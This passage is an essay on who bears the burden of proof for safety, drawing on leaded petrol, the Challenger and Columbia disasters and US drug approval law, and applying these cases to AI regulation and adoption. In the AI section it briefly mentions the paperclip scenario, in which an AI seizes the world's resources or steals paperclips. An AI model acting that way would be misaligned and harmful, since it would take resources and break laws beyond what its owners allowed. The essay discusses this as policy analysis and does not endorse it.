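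Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes a warning about leaded petrol that the chemist William Mansfield Clark sent to the United States Public Health Service in October 1922. Clark expected lead dust to hang in the air over busy streets. One official at the service wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year. He said ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, which was the approach that was working for electricity.

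Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, also asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. He and his colleagues were still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

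General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 the company gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, gained the right to veto them.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked at a Standard Oil plant making the additive in Bayway, New Jersey, died within five days, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone mad from working too hard. Reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at plants in Dayton and in Deepwater, New Jersey, where workers called the factory "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects. Counts differ, but Kovarik,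 in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, puts the number of deaths at 17 or more. Midgley washed his hands in the pure liquid in front of journalists to show that it was harmless, although he had recently spent a long holiday in Florida recovering from lead poisoning.

These factory deaths met the conditions for learning from accidents quite well. They happened in a few buildings, the symptoms were horrifying, and experts soon identified the poison. New York City and many other places stopped sales of leaded petrol, and the Ethyl Corporation later adopted safety measures that a government committee recommended for its plants.

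Nobody could tell from the deaths of men who had breathed concentrated vapour what ten years of breathing diluted exhaust would do to a child. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary results from its animal experiments and called the danger from lead in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust build up in them.

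### Kehoe's rule

Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. In his opening remarks, quoted in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), he told the participants that no federal law allowed his service to control the sale of leaded petrol between states, even if the petrol proved harmful.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, said the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone could show that it was an actual danger to the public. But he said a material this useful shouldn't be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinion". Historians call this Kehoe's rule. It presumed that the product was safe and put the burden of proof on critics, who had to show actual harm and not just a good reason to expect it.

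The medical director of a New York hospital that treated victims of the Bayway disaster argued that, because leaded petrol was under suspicion, companies should withhold it until somebody had conclusively shown that it wasn't poisonous. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, also wanted it proved harmless before it went into general use. He complained that the authorities had always waited to act until a substance had killed a number of people. That spring he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

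Most of the public health officials who attended thought it unfair to ban the product without definite proof. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales that May, and Cumming appointed a committee of medical scientists to investigate. The committee studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati, only some of whom used leaded petrol. After seven months, in January 1926, it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided the product was properly regulated.

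Nriagu notes that the committee never said leaded petrol was safe. Its members warned that longer use might lead to chronic disease and asked for public money to continue the study. Under Kehoe's rule, their report was enough for sales to resume in June 1926. The hospital director's rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market on the same findings, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

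Refusing to allow leaded petrol would probably not have cost much. The companies told the conference they had no substitute for lead, but Midgley had already written that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and in a private memo he called alcohol the fuel of the future. Refiners were selling petrol blended with both. Lead was cheaper and more profitable, and the people who decided whether to use it didn't have to pay for the damage to other people's health.

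### Who held the data

The government never paid for the follow-up study. Kehoe advised that the industry should bear the expense, and for about forty years it did. He was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and director of a laboratory that the lead industry had built for him. The industry also paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

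This made the burden of proof almost impossible for critics to meet, because the evidence they needed belonged to the companies. Even the independent committee had relied on company measurements. One of its members, Reid Hunt of Harvard, used an Ethyl Corporation test, which found that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine, to estimate how much lead people would breathe near traffic. According to Kovarik, a 1961 survey of city air found levels more than a hundred times his estimate.

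Kehoe argued that lead in the body is natural and does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. His theory was hard to test because nearly everyone in an industrial country had absorbed lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.

The main challenge came from a scientist outside the field, the geochemist Clair Patterson. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air, his clothes and his hair was contaminating the samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead, and that city air contained about 2,000 times as much as it had before industry. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding.

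In 1975 J. F. Cole made a better argument for leaded petrol. He wrote that people who want companies to prove that lead is safe never define "proof", and that nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance is harmless. This applies to Miles's "convince me" as well. A rule that requires certainty would ban everything. But somebody could have set a demanding standard that a harmless product would meet, such as passing a long study of children by researchers whom the companies didn't pay. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, eventually led a study like this. He and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after allowing for differences such as family income.

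### Sixty years to take it out

The United States phased out leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, a reason unrelated to its effect on health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut other exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. They chose to do this with catalytic converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol.

The Environmental Protection Agency also proposed limits on health grounds in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the staff member in charge struggled to find scientists who would support him in public, and few supporting studies had been published. The agency held that the law didn't require irrefutable evidence of harm. When it issued a timetable for reducing lead, the Ethyl Corporation sued, and a panel of judges struck the timetable down in 1974. The full court reversed that decision in 1976,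 ruling that the law was precautionary and let the agency act without proof of actual harm, so critics no longer had to meet Kehoe's standard.

In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996, when the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles, the average was 3.6. The World Bank estimated that year that switching to other fuels would save more than ten times its cost in health care. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to get it out. Americans burned more than six million tons of lead in those 60 years. A 2022 review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, attributes millions of early deaths worldwide to the additive and notes that scientists no longer consider any amount of lead safe.

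Leaded petrol failed all the conditions. The harm spread wherever cars were driven. It was hard to detect, because a child who did slightly worse at school didn't stand out, and bad schools or poverty could explain the difference. By the time researchers traced the harm to lead, the fuel was everywhere. Lead could be removed from petrol, but this couldn't restore what children had already lost, and old lead remains in city soil. Henderson had foreseen most of this in 1925, so the officials who presumed the fuel was safe had some reason then to doubt that they could learn from experience before the damage was widespread.

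### AI as another kind of electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method is much quicker than building products from it and getting people to use them. Electric motors hardly raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

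"AI as Normal Technology" describes the same delay in the adoption of AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of road testing had to be made safe.

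If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most AI accidents will be like electrical ones. People will discover faults while a system still has a minor job, and they won't trust it with a bigger one until it has done well. They use this to answer the fear that an AI told to make paperclips would seize the world's resources to make more of them. Long before anybody gave it that much power, they say, a robot sent to buy paperclips would have broken traffic laws or stolen the paperclips, and its owners would have shut it down. The developer would still bear a burden of proof, but customers would enforce it each time they decided whether to give the system a bigger job.

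They favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They want governments to fund research on risks, require reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers, partly because the knowledge has already spread and partly because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone at once. They add that only those developers' employees would have the access needed for safety research. Kehoe's laboratory is a good example of why that matters. They also think a state needs a justification that most reasonable people can accept before limiting anyone's freedom, and that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to provide one.

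However, leaded petrol shows that slow adoption doesn't always protect people. Lead built up over decades, which gave officials plenty of time to act, but they didn't know what was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar difficulty with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence early, which would have helped a great deal with leaded petrol in 1926.

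### Whether there is time to adapt

The strongest reply to the comparison with electricity is that people may not have decades to adapt this time. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances, so nobody can rely on them to make it safe. He was making a general point, a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. His example is flying. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled to about a hundredth of the earlier rate, even though everyone wanted safe aircraft and crashes were impossible to miss.

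A fault can last for years even when people know how to fix it. Barak mentions MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a computer file. Experts knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and saw practical attacks in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

Barak partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, since he also expects AI's effects on the economy and society to lag well behind its technical abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for officials to intervene, and they name the speed of adoption as something to watch.

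The figures for 2026 partly support both sides. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in about five years, which is fast compared with electricity but still gradual. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenues above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent, which looks rather like the early years of the electric motor.

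Adoption has been much faster inside at least one of the companies that build AI. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and code is only part of the work of developing AI. But slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against an accident that begins with the developer's own staff.

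## The Challenger and Columbia decisions

After Apollo 6, no crew could fly until NASA's engineers had explained what went wrong. The agency kept the burden of proof on the builder for the Space Shuttle too. Before each flight, the companies that made the shuttle's parts certified in writing that those parts were ready. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning. It reversed its advice within a few hours, although it had learned very little new.

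### The night before the launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each Shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol built them in segments in Utah, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The rings had to press into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, while the pressure inside the booster was bending the joint open. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and make the rings move too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

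The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains the engineers' evidence. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints and left jet-black soot. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed ring springs back. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

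Thiokol presented its case by telephone to NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Robert Lund, its head of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Someone objected that soot had leaked on another flight at 75°F. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said NASA might have to wait until April under that limit.

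Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger took off the next morning. The seals in one joint of the right booster failed, the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

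### Proving that a seal would fail

Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready, and he said he didn't realise until several days afterwards that the roles had switched. Boisjoly said the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that they couldn't have done so. The two boosters had six joints of this kind and five held, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that the cold would make the joints fail would have been wrong about most of them.

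The evidence hardly changed during the evening. In the private discussion, managers gave more weight to tests in which a ring had sealed even with a large piece cut out of it. Thiokol's final position was still that the data were inconclusive, but this was now treated as a reason to launch, when the usual rule would have been to wait.

NASA's officials remembered it differently. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like many earlier ones. They may well have been sincere. Marshall's staff were used to challenging whatever a contractor told them, which is a good habit when the contractor says its rocket is ready. But when they challenged a warning just as hard, they shifted the burden of proof to the people who wanted to wait. If the data are poor and the launch is already scheduled, asking both sides for equally good data will usually let the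 launch go ahead, even though the standard seems fair.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Its most explicit criticism of the burden of proof concerned a separate problem, ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the Shuttle orbiter, said it couldn't assure NASA that launching was safe. NASA's director of shuttle engineering didn't take this as a refusal. The Commission wrote that NASA appeared to want proof that launching was unsafe. The ice didn't cause the accident, but Thiokol and Rockwell had both faced this apparent demand within about twelve hours.

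### The missing flights

The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. That night, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings. They found damage on both warm and cold days and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the flights at 63°F or below.

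The boosters from one of the 20 warmer flights sank, so they couldn't be inspected for damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. Temperature may not explain the whole pattern, because in 1984 NASA began checking these joints for leaks with higher-pressure air, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But even among the 15 flights since the change, the corresponding chance is only about 1 in 90.

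These figures were a strong reason to wait for a warmer day, though they couldn't have proved that Challenger would fail. NASA and Thiokol already had the data. If Thiokol had been required to show that cold was harmless, somebody would probably have made the comparison before the launch.

### How damage became normal

The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and nobody raised the damage at the review before the next flight. After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 per cent and kept flying. Then, in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a booster's nozzle by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. That ring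 never sealed, and only the ring behind it held the gas back.

Mulloy responded with a "launch constraint", meant to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or had a good reason to think it wouldn't happen again. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who approved launches didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, proposed closing this one although nobody had fixed it. When the Rogers Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

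The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and described a process she called the "normalisation of deviance". People notice that something isn't working as designed, but nothing terrible happens, so they gradually come to see it as normal. They then judge the next problem against the last one instead of the original design.

Managers claimed a "safety factor of three" because the damage to the O-rings had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made an O-ring fail in a test. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared this to a bridge. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

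The 24 earlier flights still provided some evidence. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10 on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only 8 per cent. At 1 in 100, it would have been 79 per cent, so the record couldn't show whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or far lower. The record was even weaker evidence about a launch much colder than any before it, just as a series of harmless AI releases is weak evidence about a far more capable model.

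### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 among people at NASA and its contractors. The working engineers gave the higher figures, and the managers gave the very low ones. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

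The engineers also disagreed with each other. Those at the company that made the main engines put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall said 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. For the boosters, a safety officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought very careful work might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

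NASA answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* (2003) reports two fatal accidents in 113 shuttle flights up to that year. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two accidents in that many flights would be about 31 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would be less than one in a million.

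The managers' estimate amounts to 99.999 per cent safety, which is the sort of figure Miles wants to hear from AI developers. A standard of proof that requires only a figure is therefore easy to meet, so the standard must also specify what kind of evidence the figure has to come from.

### The foam that hit Columbia

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven as they returned from orbit. According to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released* (2003), the suspected cause was that foam from the fuel tank had smashed a hole in the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it on the way back.

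NASA had required that the shuttle's tank shed no debris. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that debris had hit Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and that technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen. NASA kept flying anyway, and foam strikes already concerned managers by the time of the Challenger accident.

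Soon after Columbia's last launch, a group that studied the launch film confirmed that foam had hit the Shuttle and sent clips to colleagues across NASA. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of the Shuttle in orbit but never got them, and the agency missed at least eight other opportunities to find out about the damage.

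The Board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove that it was safe. They were in an even worse position than Thiokol's engineers, because they couldn't get the pictures they needed as evidence without first making their case. The managers also had a weaker excuse, since caution required only taking pictures, not postponing a launch as it had before Challenger. Without pictures, nobody had much reason to attempt a rescue, though having them wouldn't have guaranteed one.

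NASA had known the Rogers Commission's findings on Challenger for almost 17 years when it lost Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the management of the shuttle programme "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

### A rule that still allows launches

A rule that any engineer's doubt should stop a launch would end spaceflight, because no launch is free of doubts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that rockets of all kinds still fail 2 to 5 per cent of the time, and that people who want to go to space have to accept the risk. Mulloy also had some reason to complain about a new limit on the eve of launch. The proposed limit was the lowest temperature of the rings on any earlier flight, although Thiokol had fired test motors on the ground at temperatures down to 40°F. NASA could never have flown the first Shuttle if it had refused to go beyond what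 it had already done in flight.

A workable rule therefore has to set its limits before anyone is in a hurry. On the night before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy about what the boosters' temperature limit applied to. McDonald understood that the boosters were qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy told him that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would hardly cool in several hours even at 100 degrees below zero. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that he would have expected a 53°F limit to be in the written launch criteria and that he wouldn't have launched below it.

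The rule also has to specify which doubts count and what happens if nobody can resolve them. One option is to count only doubts about parts that have no reliable backup and whose failure would kill the crew. A launch would stop if such a part faced conditions outside its tested range or had behaved in a way its designers didn't expect, and it would wait if the evidence was inconclusive. This rule would have grounded the Shuttle well before January 1986, perhaps for a long time, since Thiokol's engineers thought some of the permanent repairs would take several years.

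Somebody has to be able to make exceptions, but it shouldn't be the person responsible for keeping the project on schedule. Mulloy could both impose a launch constraint and waive it. The Shuttle's software had a better system, in which a separate group tested every program as a suspicious customer would, and any error it found led to a careful investigation. Feynman thought this work was excellent. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary after so many successful flights.

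A part can also become less safe with age, so an approval needs an expiry date. The Columbia board wanted NASA to recertify the whole Shuttle if it was going to fly beyond 2010. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said the Shuttle might not pass or the process might be too expensive, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

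## Drug approval since 1938

NASA, as the customer, required the Shuttle's contractors to certify that their parts were ready. Drug companies in the United States faced no similar requirement until 1938 and could sell a new drug without testing it. Congress put the burden of proof on them that year and made it much heavier in 1962. The 1962 law is probably the best-known "default unsafe" rule in everyday use, and it is one of the few whose costs economists have tried to measure.

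### A medicine that nobody had tested

Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that people in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous before the company sent out 633 shipments. Diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze, destroys the kidneys.

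The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on the grave of a mill worker, whose family had followed custom by leaving the medicines from his sickroom there.

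Selling a poisonous medicine wasn't illegal. The FDA could seize this one only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

These deaths largely met the conditions for learning from accidents. Doctors in Tulsa raised the alarm about a month after the first shipments, and the American Medical Association's laboratory soon identified the poison. But according to Ballentine, a few simple animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have revealed the danger. Even when people can learn quickly from an accident, testing first is better if the test is cheap and the accident kills a hundred people. The company's owner said he couldn't have foreseen the results. He could have, by testing the drug or checking the journals, but the law didn't require him to do either.

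### When the regulator is silent

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's own history, the Act required manufacturers to prove a drug safe before selling it. Manufacturers did bear the burden of proof, but a drug could also reach the market because officials took no action.

Under the original text (Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), a company had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed it, which it could do for up to 180 days after filing. Officials could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or didn't show that the drug was safe. A company with no evidence should therefore have been refused, but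 this depended on an official reading the application and objecting before the deadline.

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA kept it off the American market under the 1938 Act. Some American doctors still received it for experiments, because the law exempted drugs under investigation and the government controlled their distribution only lightly.

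Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed a law on this without the news about thalidomide. The existing safety rule had mostly kept that disaster out of the United States, but it still led to a new law, which mainly added a requirement that companies show their drugs worked.

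The *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred companies from selling a new drug until the government had approved it. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if they missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Later versions of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) have kept this rule.

If the FDA did not respond to an application, the company could sell its drug under the 1938 law but not under the 1962 law. Both laws put the burden of proof on the seller, but they led to different errors when the FDA was slow or short of staff. Before 1962, a bad drug could reach the market because nobody had read its application, whereas since then a good drug has been kept off the market until somebody reads its application. A company with a doubtful drug therefore had reason to hope for overworked officials under the first law, but under the second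 their backlog delays its drug along with everyone else's.

The 1962 law also changed what happened after a drug went on sale. Under the 1938 text, officials could suspend a drug if new evidence showed that it was unsafe or if the application contained a false statement, so once sales began, the burden of proof was mostly on them. Since 1962, officials have also had to withdraw approval if new evidence means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe, and they can suspend it immediately if the danger is urgent. Companies have to keep records of patients' experiences and report them when officials require it. Under the 1962 law, gaps in the evidence count against the seller, whereas they helped the leaded petrol industry, which held the data.

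Congress also let officials demand animal tests before a company tried a drug on people. Researchers had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and get their consent, with some exceptions. A drug company may therefore need permission well before it has anything to sell. People who worry about accidents inside AI companies want something similar.

Congress required companies to show that a drug worked by providing "substantial evidence", which meant adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that it had the claimed effect. This is a counterexample to the complaint by J. F. Cole, who defended leaded petrol, that people who demand proof never define it. The standard was much less than certainty, but some companies couldn't meet it. The FDA withdrew approval from products containing citrus bioflavonoid because their maker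 submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies. The maker argued that an exemption for certain older drugs covered the products, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973.

### Fewer new drugs

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. The average fell to 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Some of this fall might have happened without the new law, since the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law.

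Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law. He used figures for 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. His equation accounted for the drop before 1962 and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. Mulligan (2022) describes the estimated effect as a fall of about 60 per cent, with a standard error of less than 2.5 drugs a year. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check on the estimate. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

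If the missing drugs were useless, their absence did no harm. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs after some experience with them. But drugs from before 1962 had kept their share of prescriptions after four years, at only slightly lower prices. He concluded that few had been useless, and that patients were losing 300 to 400 million dollars a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared. Weaker competition cost them about another 50 million. They saved much less by not buying useless drugs, so the law was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the five billion dollars Americans spent on drugs each year.

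The main weakness in this argument is its assumption that doctors learn quickly. Many patients recover no matter what they take, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and believe it works. Controlled trials exist largely because of this problem. A former medical director of a drug company told Kefauver's hearings that by the time doctors learned what the company had known from the start, the company had two new products to replace the old one.

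Using expert reviews from the American Medical Association, Peltzman also classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20 per cent) as ineffective, unproven or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10 per cent) from 1964–70. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. He calculated that the money saved was still too little to make up for the lost drugs.

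His forecast of 41 drugs a year is also less certain than its small standard error suggests, because he estimated four numbers from 15 years of data and other things may have changed after 1962. Thalidomide could have made companies more careful whatever Congress did. The missing drugs may also have been less important than average, since average yearly sales of a new drug rose from about 1.7 million dollars for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to 3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71. But new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20 to 5.5 per cent, so the extra sales per drug didn't make up for the smaller number of drugs.

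Drugs also became much more expensive to develop. *Assessing the Impact of Field-of-Use Restrictions in Patent Licensing Agreements* gives an average cost of $1.2 million for a new chemical entity in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1973. The law probably caused a substantial part of the decline in new drugs, though perhaps not all of it.

Peltzman's paper doesn't cover the law's effects on safety, and he called its analysis "inadequate" for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He added that in his longer study, including these drugs made the law look worse. Such drugs matter most for Miles's argument because it is about extreme outcomes. A tax of 5 to 10 per cent would be a cheap way to prevent a catastrophe, but delaying an unusually good product can do far more harm than such a tax, as the benefits of approving Covid-19 vaccines quickly in 2020 showed.

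### How many useless drugs to let through

The victims of a wrong approval can be identified. The FDA's inspectors went from door to door asking what had happened to each bottle of the elixir. Nobody can trace the victims of a wrong refusal this way, because a patient who dies for lack of a drug that a company abandoned looks like any other patient who dies of the same disease. Officials can therefore expect more blame for a wrong approval than for a wrong refusal, which gives them a reason to be too strict.

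In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measured both errors by their effect on patients' health. They modelled a trial in which half the patients take a new drug and the rest take a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either has a fixed benefit or only causes side effects. It passes if the patients who take it do better than the rest by more than a set amount.

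Requiring stronger evidence lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more good ones. A larger trial can reduce both errors, but more patients then receive the worse treatment while it runs. The usual design gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing and an effective one about an 80 per cent chance, so it would wrongly reject about one effective drug in five. Montazerhodjat and Lo call these figures arbitrary and say researchers took them from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

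Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used American data on the death and disability that each disease causes to estimate the harm from wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a drug. They also assumed a probability, before the trial began, that the drug worked. They then calculated the trial size and pass mark that would do the least expected harm to present and future patients. In the published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), the optimal chance of passing a useless drug was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The 2015 version gave 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

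By these figures, the FDA is too strict with drugs for some diseases and too lax with drugs for others. Only about 1 per cent of patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer live for five years, so they lose little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing an effective one. Patients with milder diseases have more to lose from side effects.

A critic on a blog of The BMJ, a medical journal, called a lower standard for pancreatic cancer a bad idea. In the model, a fixed share of the drugs entering trials are useless. But if a useless drug had a one in four chance of approval, companies would have more reason to submit such drugs, and the best pass mark would have to be stricter. Still, it seems right that the seller can bear the burden of proof for every drug while the standard of proof varies with the harm each error would do.

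### A rule for release

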